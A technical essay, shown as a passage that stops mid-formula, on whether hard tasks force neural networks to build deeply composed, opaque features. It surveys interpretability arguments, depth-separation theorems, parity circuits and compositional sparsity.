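# Whether hard tasks require features that are deeply composed and opaque

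## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network consists of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network does its task well, and nobody writes the rules it ends up using. Each layer works on the results of earlier layers, so the network can build complicated properties of its input out of simpler ones. An image classifier might detect edges, then curves, then a wheel, then a car.

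People can inspect every number inside a neural network and still be unable to say how it reached an answer. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to read, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Yet nobody can turn the trained network's millions of weights into an account of how it tells a cat from a dog. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that account by deriving a network's behaviour from its weights and structure. One line of argument holds that this must fail for the most capable systems because they build features on top of other features.

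### Networks, layers and features

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A standard choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A threshold unit instead outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A network's depth is the number of successive steps, and its width is the number of units working in parallel at each step.

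The transformer, the design behind large language models, handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Each layer adds its output to this vector, called the residual stream, so later layers can use the sum of what earlier layers added. A full pass through the layers produces one new token, which becomes input for the next pass. When a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, that text is called its chain of thought. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) treat the chain of thought as a readable bottleneck that a calculation has to go through if it has too many successive steps for one pass.

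A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and uses. It is carried by a neuron or by a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers its units output on a given input. A composed feature is one that the network computes from features it computed earlier. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that no satisfying formal definition of "feature" exists, but this working definition is enough to state the argument.

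Features do not always correspond to single neurons. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which works as long as few are active at once. Researchers dispute how much this explains. A sparse autoencoder, a tool built on the hypothesis, is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

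Theorists who study depth mostly use a simpler object, the Boolean circuit. This is a network of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turns input bits into an output bit. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

### Four claims and what would break them

The pessimistic argument has four steps:

1. Hard tasks need many dependent steps of computation, each waiting on the result of the one before.
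2. A network that performs those steps holds features that nobody can define except through earlier features.
3. Such features are opaque.
4. So no explanation of limited length covers a capable system.

For short, these are the depth claim, the composition claim, the opacity claim and the length claim.

The depth claim has theoretical support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, point to problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time but that, under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit of reasonable size can solve. One such problem is planning when the results of actions depend partly on chance. But they use "hard tasks" to mean tasks that benefit from a lot of serial computation, which makes the claim close to true by definition. The claim is more worth debating when "hard tasks" means tasks that take skilled people a long time or that weaker models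 fail. It would be false if such tasks could mostly be solved with breadth, meaning a large store of facts and many small judgements made in parallel. For example, nearly everyone would fail a quiz on forty obscure subjects, even though each answer takes only one lookup.

Even if the depth claim holds, the composition claim can fail. The dependent steps may happen outside the network, as when a language model writes its intermediate results as text in a chain of thought. Or the network may compute a feature from earlier features even though the feature can be defined without them. Poggio (2026) argues that every efficiently computable function can be written as a composition of small functions, each with only a few inputs. Such a form guarantees a step-by-step route to the answer, but does not establish whether a given network takes that route or whether the route is the only way to say what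 the result means.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that composed features are opaque. In the discussion under *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a LessWrong essay, the essayist says that the hypothesis that a network computes with features is logically independent of the hypothesis that people can understand those features. The opacity claim would be false if composed features mostly had usable descriptions, and there is a case that composition makes a network easier to understand. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares ways of coding coloured shapes in neurons. If one neuron stands for green and another for square, someone who understands the individual neurons understands every combination, so the work grows with the number of features rather than the far larger number of combinations. A dense code that packs all the coloured shapes onto four neurons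 in superposition has no parts that can be understood separately in this way. Olah's point applies only partly to deeply composed features, because it concerns features that sit side by side in one representation, which is a milder form of composition than computing one feature from others.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a machine's computation but that no translation can make comprehensible to people. It treats the conjecture that few or none exist as almost a precondition of the field, but does not argue that it is true. evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, reports Olah's guess that concepts get crisper as models improve, up to about human level, and beyond that stay crisp but become alien. If he is right, the problem begins when a system's concepts go beyond human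 ones, regardless of how many layers it took to compute them.

Defenders of the length claim tend to argue from the quantity of information in a model, which needs none of the other three claims. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that a paragraph could capture what it does. If one could, a much smaller model should have been enough. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe, where three rules give unbeatable play across 255,168 possible games, with Go, for which nobody has found a compact set of rules. They expect broadly capable systems to compress even less, because most of what such systems know is arbitrary detail about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them, but nobody could derive these facts from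 a principle. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, similarly prove that in a complex enough environment, no system can combine good performance with an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. This bound comes from the complexity of the environment, not the number of layers.

The length claim could therefore be true while the opacity claim is false. As evhub describes it, Olah hopes to turn a network into code that people could still understand, even if it were as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. A short account that covers what people want to know, at the precision they need, would refute the length claim. Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't rule out such an account, because it concerns only complete faithfulness. But Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a compressed account drops the rare cases, where risks often lie.

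### What "needed" and "opaque" can mean

The claim that a task needs composed features can mean three things. The strongest version is that no small shallow network computes the function, which requires a mathematical proof. A weaker version, about learning algorithms, is that training cannot find such a network even if one exists. The weakest is that training does not find one in practice, which researchers can check by examining trained networks. Each version implies the next, but not the reverse. Finding composed features in a trained model shows what training did in that case, but a small shallow network that does the same job may still exist.

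"Opaque" is also ambiguous. A feature may be opaque to people, meaning that no description of it is useful to a human reader. It may be opaque to short formal description, meaning that every program or formula that specifies it is long. Or it may be opaque to present tools, which is the easiest kind of opacity to observe and the least permanent. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) using a Fourier transform. Researchers did not see this strategy at first, but they could understand it well once someone had found it.

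Human opacity and formal opacity can each occur without the other. The kernel-sized program would be long but readable. The reverse case appears in *The limited upside of interpretability*, which appeals to computational irreducibility. Some systems have no simplified model that predicts their future state, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Needing many dependent steps doesn't establish the length claim, however, because an irreducible system may follow simple rules that people know exactly. Its mechanism then has a short description, but people have no shortcut for predicting its behavior. Whether that description counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for.

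### The parity of sixteen bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Sixteen bits have 2^16 = 65,536 possible settings.

An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To combine sixteen bits, eight XOR gates take them in pairs, four more combine those results, then two, then one, for a total of 15 gates and a depth of 4. In *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, Wesonga (2026) builds a balanced tree of this kind from gates with a bounded number of inputs and proves that its size for n bits is at most 5n², or 1,280 for sixteen bits.

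A two-step circuit for the parity of sixteen bits has a row of AND gates, each taking any number of bits or negated bits, and one OR gate over the whole row. Every AND gate that can output 1 must depend on all sixteen bits. If one left out bit 7, flipping that bit in an input that switches the gate on would leave the circuit's output at 1, although the parity had changed and the output should now be 0. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) gives this proof for the mirror-image form, an AND of ORs. A gate that depends on all sixteen bits switches on for exactly one input, and half of the 65,536 inputs have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2^15 = 32,768 AND gates and is in effect a lookup table of the odd inputs. Extra layers of AND and OR gates reduce the number needed, but at any fixed depth it still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits, as Wesonga's computer-checked proof confirms.

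Threshold units change the picture completely. Let unit G₁ output 1 when at least one bit is on, G₂ when at least two are on, and so forth up to G₁₆. If s bits are on, the units up to Gₛ output 1 and the others output 0. The sum

G₁ − G₂ + G₃ − … − G₁₆

then comes to 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. With five bits on, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. An appendix to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) sets out this construction, and it takes a single hidden layer of sixteen units. Sixteen ReLU neurons will do as well, since

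ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s−1) + 2·ReLU(s−2) − … − 2·ReLU(s−15)

equals the parity for every s from 0 to 16.

So whether a task needs depth depends on the building blocks. Parity needs depth if they are AND and OR gates, but not if they are threshold units. The depth also depends on how steps are counted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow each gate at most two inputs, so adding sixteen numbers takes a tree of depth 4, the same depth as the XOR tree. By that rule, the network with one hidden layer takes ten steps, because the hidden layer and the output each take four levels of addition and a threshold. Their own worked example, which has two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, has depth 9.

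The size of a circuit also depends on how often its answer has to be right. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) describes a circuit that computes parity correctly on 99% of n-bit inputs with a number of threshold gates proportional to √n. This is possible because the number of 1s in a random input is nearly always close to n/2. For sixteen bits, the ten units G₄ to G₁₃ and a constant are right on 99.6% of inputs. The size of an explanation also depends on the accuracy required, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* repeats the maxim that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision.

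The XOR tree also shows that a composed feature can be transparent. One gate in the second row computes "XOR of bits 5 to 8" from two gates below it, and that phrase describes the feature exactly. The feature can also be defined without mentioning the lower gates, as whether an odd number of bits 5 to 8 are on. Parity is an easy case, though, because people had the concept before any network computed it, so the example doesn't show how many composed features are transparent.

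The OR of ANDs, by contrast, is as shallow as a parity circuit built from those parts can be, and each of its 32,768 AND gates is easy to read. But it is useless as an explanation to anyone who doesn't already know that the circuit computes parity. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) argues that claims of inherent explainability typically cover a model's atomic parts, while the way those parts combine needs a separate explanation. This is why people can explain a simple regression but not a very large one, even though both are shallow.

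## Functions that shallow networks cannot compute at reasonable size

With enough neurons, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. For these functions, depth can therefore matter only for how large the network must be. A depth separation is a proof that some function needs only a modest-sized deeper network but an enormous shallower one. Most theorists count the output step as a layer, so depth 2 means one hidden layer and depth 3 means two.

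### A sawtooth from forty units

The tent map takes a number x between 0 and 1. It doubles x if x is at most 1/2, and otherwise doubles the distance from x to 1, so its graph climbs from 0 to 1 and comes back down. Two ReLUs produce it:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

Up to x = 1/2, only the first term is active, so the slope is 2. Past that point, the second term adds a slope of −4, making the total slope −2.

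Applying a second tent map to the result gives T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It does the same as x goes from 1/2 to 1 and T(x) falls back to 0. T(T(x)) therefore has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2^k pieces, with slopes of 2^k and −2^k. Each copy takes one hidden layer of two units, so k copies take 2k units.

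Placing units side by side in one layer produces far fewer linear pieces than stacking them in successive layers. In a single hidden layer, each ReLU bends the graph at one point, so w units give at most w + 1 pieces. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) bounds the number of pieces in deeper networks layer by layer. A weighted sum of w piecewise-linear functions bends only where one of them bends, so if each has at most k pieces, the sum has at most wk. A ReLU then cuts each piece at most once, where it crosses zero, which at most doubles the count. Each layer therefore multiplies the maximum number of pieces by at most 2w, and L hidden layers of width w give at most (2w)^L pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

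Composing twenty tent maps gives 1,048,576 linear pieces from 40 units. A single hidden layer needs about a million units to match that. With two hidden layers of width w, (2w)² must be at least 2^20, so w must be at least 512. Twice that width is enough if the twenty maps are split into two groups of ten and each layer computes one group's smaller sawtooth with 1,024 units. Other equal splits work the same way.

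| Hidden layers | Smallest width the bound permits | Width that works | Total units at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

Adding a second hidden layer reduces the number of units by 99.8%, and going from ten layers to twenty doesn't reduce it further. The required width still grows exponentially with k for any fixed number of layers, but the comparison of 40 units with a million holds only when the shallow network is limited to one hidden layer.

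Telgarsky's theorem also covers approximation. The sawtooth crosses the height 1/2 once on every piece, and a graph with few pieces cannot cross it as often. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units is used to classify whether the sawtooth is above or below 1/2. By Telgarsky's counting lemma, the network is wrong throughout more than 49% of the intervals between crossings, which is hardly better than chance. The full theorem shows that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can compute a function that differs by at least 1/64 on average from the output of every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units.

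The sawtooth function is extremely steep. With k = 20, moving the input by a millionth can swing the output from 0 to 1. The network gets this steepness by doubling the slope at every layer, which a count of neurons doesn't reflect. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) instead measures the size of the weights multiplied along each path through the network. If that measure is held fixed, then for ReLU networks with one input, depth enlarges the set of available functions by at most a constant factor, however many layers there are, and the deep network's advantage on the sawtooth disappears. Which measure is more relevant depends on what training favours.

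The advantage of depth depends on the building blocks, as the parity example showed, and here it also depends on x being given as a single real number. If x is given as binary digits, let b be the twentieth digit and y the fraction formed by the digits after it. Applying the tent map twenty times then gives |b − y|, which equals ReLU(b − y) + ReLU(y − b), so two units in one hidden layer can replace the forty.

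### One hidden layer against two

Sawtooth functions separate networks of fixed depth from networks whose depth grows. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a function of d inputs for which a single extra layer makes an exponential difference to the network size required. The function is approximately radial, meaning its value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. It can be pictured as about d² thin concentric shells, with a value of +1 on some and −1 on others.

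A network with two hidden layers can approximate this function with a width that grows a little more slowly than d⁵. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, and the second computes the function's value from the sum of those squares, which is the squared distance. A network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d. This holds for practically every activation function and for weights of any size.

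The proof decomposes functions into waves, each with a direction and a frequency. A neuron in the first layer responds to one weighted sum of the inputs, so its output varies along only one direction, and its waves all lie on one line through the origin in frequency space. A layer of w neurons gives w such lines, which the spread of the input distribution thickens into tubes. The radial function alternates quickly, so it has strong high-frequency waves, equally in all directions. When the input dimension d is large, the tubes cover only about w·e^(−d) of all directions at high frequencies. Unless w is exponential in d, most of the function's high-frequency waves fall outside the tubes.

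*Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) gives a shorter proof with a simpler function. The input is two vectors x and x′ of length 1, drawn uniformly, and the target is sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩), where ⟨x, x′⟩ is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). Squares are again enough for the first hidden layer, because half the sum of (xᵢ + x′ᵢ)² is 1 + ⟨x, x′⟩. The second hidden layer applies the sine.

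Daniely proves the lower bound by splitting functions on the sphere into components of increasing degree. The sine oscillates so fast that no polynomial of degree below d² approximates it well, so a fixed share of it lies in components of degree d² or more. Each such degree has a huge number of independent functions, and a single neuron depends on x and x′ along only one direction each, so it can match only a tiny part of the target there. If no weight exceeds 2^d, the network needs a number of neurons exponential in d·log d. Eldan and Shamir need no limit on the weights, but their input distribution has heavy tails, whereas Daniely's is uniform.

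### The Boolean ancestor

These theorems have a precedent in older work on circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. In 1986, Johan Håstad proved that such a circuit of depth D needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(D−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits, where the constant c depends only on D.

Håstad's argument removes layers one at a time. It fixes most of the input bits at random, which very likely settles any gate with many inputs, since one 0 settles an AND and one 1 settles an OR. The bottom two layers are then usually simple enough to rewrite with the ANDs and ORs in the opposite order. One of the rewritten layers merges with the layer above, making the circuit one layer shallower. If the original circuit computed parity, the new one still computes parity or its opposite on the bits left free. After enough rounds, a very shallow and simple circuit would have to compute the parity of many bits,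 which it can't.

The exponent in the bound falls from order n at depth 2 to √n at depth 3 and the cube root of n at depth 4, so the first extra layer helps a great deal here too. For sixteen bits, a third layer reduces the number of gates from 32,769 to 73. The smaller circuit splits the bits into four groups of four. For each group, eight ORs together test whether the number of 1s is odd, and eight more test whether it is even. Eight ANDs then cover the combinations of odd and even groups that make the total odd, and a final OR joins them.

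For four decades nobody proved a stronger bound of this kind for any explicit function. Parity and the other functions that depend only on how many inputs are 1 could not have provided one, because *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) shows that they all have circuits essentially as small as parity's. OpenAI found a different sort of function in 2026. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), for every constant A, this function requires more than 2^(A√n) gates at depth three once n is large enough. Chukhin extended the result to every fixed depth, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) improved on Chukhin's bound. This is a breakthrough for circuit theory, though the exponent rises only slightly above √n. It changes little for neural networks, because a neuron can do far more than an AND or OR gate.

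### Steepness, accuracy and the choice of inputs

Eldan and Shamir's function and Daniely's both change quickly. Daniely's sine goes through d³ full cycles as the inner product runs from −1 to 1. This makes it hard to tell whether shallow networks fail because the input has many dimensions or because the target is steep. Dividing the function by its greatest slope makes it less steep, but the allowed error then has to shrink by the same factor. Stretching the input space also reduces the slope, but it moves the inputs further apart.

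Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, studied radial functions with all three quantities fixed: the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, the output never changes by more than the input moves, and the required accuracy is a constant ε. The exponential gap then disappears, because one hidden layer suffices with a width that grows only polynomially in the number of dimensions.

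The polynomial has a very high degree. The width in their theorem is d/ε raised to a power proportional to 1/ε⁹, so at an accuracy of 0.1 the power is a constant times a billion. They think the 1/ε⁹ may be reducible to a smaller power of 1/ε. Still, the result shows that dimension alone did not cause the exponential growth in the earlier examples. They also prove that no bound can be polynomial in both the dimension and 1/ε, so a second hidden layer can still help greatly when the required accuracy increases with the dimension.

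For functions that are not radial, however, *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) proves an exponential gap with bounded steepness, a ball of radius 1 and a fixed accuracy of 0.05. It embeds a Boolean problem in the ball as a continuous function. The problem is to decide whether the number of positions where two strings of bits both have a 1 is odd. Two hidden layers can approximate the function at polynomial size, while a single hidden layer needs exponential width or exponentially large weights.

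The inputs in this construction cluster around exponentially many separate points. Hsu and colleagues had already proved that if inputs are spread uniformly over a cube, a network with one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every function of bounded steepness to any fixed accuracy. An exponential gap between one and two hidden layers therefore requires a target that gets steeper, an accuracy that gets stricter, or inputs that are far from uniform. Real inputs are far from uniform, since nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, so the theorem doesn't show that real tasks are easy for shallow networks. But nobody has shown that photographs or sentences cluster in the way the hard example requires.

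### The barrier at greater depths

Modern networks have dozens of layers or more, so comparing one hidden layer with two is far from practice. A more relevant theorem would show, for example, that some function needs exponential width with ten layers but not with eleven. For years nobody could prove such a result for ReLU networks beyond depth 3, and *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) explained why.

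Vardi and Shamir's explanation uses threshold circuits, which are networks of threshold units with bits as inputs. They show how to replace any polynomial-size ReLU network of fixed depth k with one of depth 3k + 3 whose weights are of moderate size. Most layers of the replacement form a threshold circuit. If the original function needs many layers, this circuit must need many too, because a shallower circuit would make the whole network shallower. Proving a depth separation for neural networks would therefore also prove one for threshold circuits.

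A separation between ReLU depth 4 and some larger fixed depth would also separate threshold circuits of depth 2, with unrestricted weights, from those of some larger depth. A separation starting from ReLU depth 5 would do the same for threshold depth 3. Both threshold problems have been open for decades. Razborov and Rudich identified a further obstacle, which applies from ReLU depth 6 onward. Most known proofs that a function is hard for some type of circuit also yield an efficient test for telling hard functions from easy ones. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can apparently compute pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient test can distinguish from random functions. If they can, no such test exists for these circuits, and a proof would need a new kind of argument.

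Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not cover a separation of depth 3 from depth 4, but they also show that the usual examples, functions that depend only on the distance from the origin or only on one coordinate, cannot provide one. If networks of some fixed depth compute such a function at polynomial size, then networks of depth 3 do too. The barrier does not apply to Telgarsky's theorem, which compares networks of fixed depth with networks whose depth grows.

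*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, August 2026) proves an exponential separation between every pair of neighbouring depths. The construction extends the tent map, which folds an interval so that its two halves land on the same range. Safran's extra layer folds d-dimensional space so that 2^d small cubes all land on one cube, so whatever function comes next is repeated 2^d times. Each ReLU neuron in the first layer bends only along one flat boundary, and the cubes are positioned so that no flat boundary crosses more than d of them. A first layer with w neurons is therefore linear on all but at most wd of the cubes. Where it is linear, it merges into the second layer, leaving a network with one layer fewer that must match the previous hard function. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a linear function that must match a tent map, which is impossible.

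By Safran's theorem, a depth-3 network in fifty dimensions needs more than 5 trillion neurons in one layer to approximate a particular function with squared error below 1/24, while at depth 4 a constant times 6.25 million neurons are enough. But all the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, in this case at a distance of at least 2^(250,000c) for some constant c. Rescaling the inputs brings them closer but makes the function exponentially steep. Vardi and Shamir's barrier assumes that nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, so Safran's theorem avoids the barrier without refuting it.

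Other recent results avoid the threshold-circuit problem by requiring exact answers. Safran also builds a function of moderate steepness on an ordinary cube that depth 4 computes at polynomial size, whereas depth 3 needs exponential width to match it at every point. A shallower network might still approximate it well. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) proves that, for a certain function of n bits, any network of width w and depth r that computes it exactly must have w^r at least proportional to 2^n. This is the same trade-off between width and depth as for the sawtooth. The function has more than two possible outputs. For yes-or-no outputs, the threshold-circuit problem returns, because ReLUs can imitate threshold gates with little added size.

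Progress on the threshold-circuit problems has been small. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves that a certain function needs about n^2.5 gates at depth 2, the first improvement in a decade. At depth 3, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) extends an existing bound of roughly n^1.5 gates from threshold units to sigmoid units, which are smooth versions of them. Both bounds are polynomial, and breaking the barrier would require bounds that grow faster than every polynomial.

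The fact that people would naturally compute something in stages is only weak evidence that a network has to. For example, the obvious way to find the largest of several numbers is a knockout tournament, which needs more rounds as the field grows, but a network with two hidden layers can find the exact maximum of up to ten numbers. Researchers had conjectured that two hidden layers were not enough for even five. As Safran recounts, Bakaev and colleagues refuted this, and Rueß and colleagues have since proved the result for up to ten. Whether two hidden layers suffice for eleven is unknown.

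### Hard at every depth

Some proofs that a function is hard show nothing about depth. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes AI-written, computer-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released that month. The result concerns arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. VP contains the families of polynomials, of moderate degree, that such circuits can compute at polynomial size. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. The theorem shows that the permanent needs more than polynomially many gates.

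The theorem's lower bound on size applies to circuits of any depth, so it doesn't support the idea that hard tasks require more layers.

Small arithmetic circuits can often be made shallow. In 1983 Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff showed that any polynomial-size circuit for a polynomial of moderate degree can be rebuilt with a depth of only about the square of a logarithm, while keeping its size polynomial. Reducing the circuit to a fixed number of layers takes more gates. Four layers can compute the determinant of an n × n matrix with about n^(c√n) gates for some constant c, which is more than any polynomial but far fewer than the n! terms of the written-out formula. Some of this increase is unavoidable. A small circuit can multiply a long chain of matrices if its depth is unrestricted, but a circuit of any fixed depth needs superpolynomial size.

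### From built functions to real tasks

Theorists designed most of these functions to be hard for shallow networks. The gap between shallow and deep networks tends to be smaller for more familiar functions. For example, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves that, in sigmoid networks with weights of moderate size, computing the parity of n bits takes roughly n² connections with one hidden layer and about n with two. The proven gap for approximating the maximum of several numbers is also polynomial. Reductions of this size would be useful in practice, but a shallow network could make up for the lack of depth with more width. Telgarsky also considered how many functions could replace the sawtooth and concluded that their population is "quite modest".

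The proofs also give little support to the later steps of the pessimistic argument, because their composed features are easy to describe, like the gates of the XOR tree. After j tent maps, the sawtooth network holds 2^j times the distance from x to the nearest multiple of 2/2^j, which can be stated without referring to any earlier layer. Eldan and Shamir's network first computes a squared distance, and Daniely's an inner product. Unlike parity, these functions need more than one hidden layer to keep a neural network at a reasonable size, yet their intermediate features are still transparent. The caveat about parity applies here too, since people can only prove theorems about functions they can describe.

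None of the theorems covers translation, medical diagnosis or writing software. A depth separation needs an exact definition of the function and its inputs, and nobody has one for these tasks. Such a task would inherit a lower bound if it contained one of the hard functions as a special case, with inputs in the form the theorem assumes. A language model receives text as separate tokens, so a request to apply the tent map twenty times to a number written in binary has the two-unit shortcut. Even if a task did contain a hard function, training might not be able to find the deep solution.

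The lack of a theorem about how many layers programming needs is at most weak evidence that shallow networks would be enough, because proofs of hardness are scarce everywhere. A random function of n bits almost certainly needs exponentially many gates. Yet *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* reports that the best lower bound proved for an explicit function is about 3.5n gates, for circuits of two-input gates with no limit on depth.

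## Functions built out of small functions

Proving that a deep network can compute something is much easier than proving that shallow networks cannot, because it takes a single construction rather than an argument that rules out every shallow network. Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT has proved that deep networks can compute a very large class of functions. Their idea is that a deep network needs relatively few units to compute a function of many inputs if the function breaks up into steps that each take only a few inputs.

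Such steps form a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never loop back. Each node applies a small function to its inputs, and the last node gives the output. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it can be written as such a graph in which no node takes more than a small fixed number of inputs and the number of nodes grows at most polynomially with d.

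The standard example has eight inputs and seven two-input functions arranged as a binary tree:

f = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) ).

The XOR tree for parity has the same shape.

### A hundred million parameters against 800

Suppose a function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, never changes faster than its inputs do. Estimating its value everywhere to within about 0.1 requires sampling it on a grid with roughly ten points along each axis, or 10^d points in all. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

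Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved that deep networks can avoid the curse when the function has a suitable graph. As Danhofer and colleagues state the theorem, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to reach accuracy ε, while a deep network that follows the graph needs about d·ε^(−2). Ignoring constants, for the eight-input tree and an accuracy of 0.1, the shallow network needs 10^8 parameters and the deep network needs 8 × 100 = 800. With sixteen inputs, the shallow network needs 10^16 and the deep network 1,600.

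The proof applies the shallow bound to each node separately. A node has only two inputs, so a small network with about ε^(−2) parameters can imitate it, and the tree has d − 1 nodes. (With seven nodes the count is really 700.) The remaining worry is that errors build up when one imitation feeds another. If P, P₁ and P₂ imitate h, h₁ and h₂, then

|h(h₁, h₂) − P(P₁, P₂)| ≤ |h(h₁, h₂) − h(P₁, P₂)| + |h(P₁, P₂) − P(P₁, P₂)|.

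The last term is the node's own error, at most ε. The term before it is the error that comes from its inputs, which depends on how steep h is. The theorem assumes that no node enlarges the errors it receives, so the tree's three levels produce a total error of at most 3ε. To get 0.1 overall, each node needs an accuracy of 0.1/3, which takes about 7 × 30² = 6,300 parameters. That is more than 800 but far fewer than a hundred million. Steeper nodes can make errors grow fast. If every level doubles the error it receives, the same repeated doubling that made the sawtooth steep multiplies an error by about a million over twenty levels.

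The gap also depends on how smooth the functions are. If they have m bounded derivatives, the two counts become ε^(−d/m) and (d − 1)·ε^(−2/m). For eight inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, again without constants, this gives:

| Bounded derivatives (m) | One hidden layer | Deep network on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 22 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 |

The constants may be large, so these are not the sizes of real networks. But the deep network's advantage is greatest when the function has many inputs and is not very smooth.

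The hundred million is also a weaker result than the 800, because it is what the worst function of eight inputs with one bounded derivative requires. Tree-shaped functions are a small subset of these functions, and the theorem doesn't show that any of them is as hard as the worst. Poggio and colleagues rely for that on separate lower bounds for particular functions, including the depth separations of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir.

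Some tree-shaped functions need no depth. The sum of eight numbers is a tree of seven two-number additions, but a single neuron can compute it in one step. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2017) note in *When and Why Are Deep Networks Better than Shallow Ones?* that a composition of simple functions can be more complex than the function it produces, in which case a shallow network is more efficient. For example, squaring a positive number and then taking the square root returns the original number.

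Poggio and colleagues use multiplication as their main example. When every input is 1 or −1, the product of the inputs is their parity, and they conclude that a deep network can represent parity with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one. Håstad's bound supports this conclusion for AND and OR gates, but the conclusion is wrong for neurons, as we saw with the sixteen-ReLU network for parity.

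To separate the effect of depth from that of using small steps, they also trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In two five-layer networks, each unit in the convolutional layers took its input from a 3 × 3 patch of the layer below. One reused the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks normally do, and the other did not. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks with two and five layers. Depth alone therefore wasn't enough on this task, and local connections mattered more than shared weights. This is one small dataset, but the results fit the theory well.

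### The hardest small function sets the rate

A cheap network is of little use if finding it takes an impossible amount of data. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, worked out how many noisy examples it takes to estimate a composed function. For a general function of d inputs with smoothness β (roughly, its number of bounded derivatives, with fractions allowed), the best achievable squared error after n examples shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β+d)). If the function is a composition whose i-th component functions take tᵢ inputs each, the error instead shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like the slowest of the terms

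n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ)).

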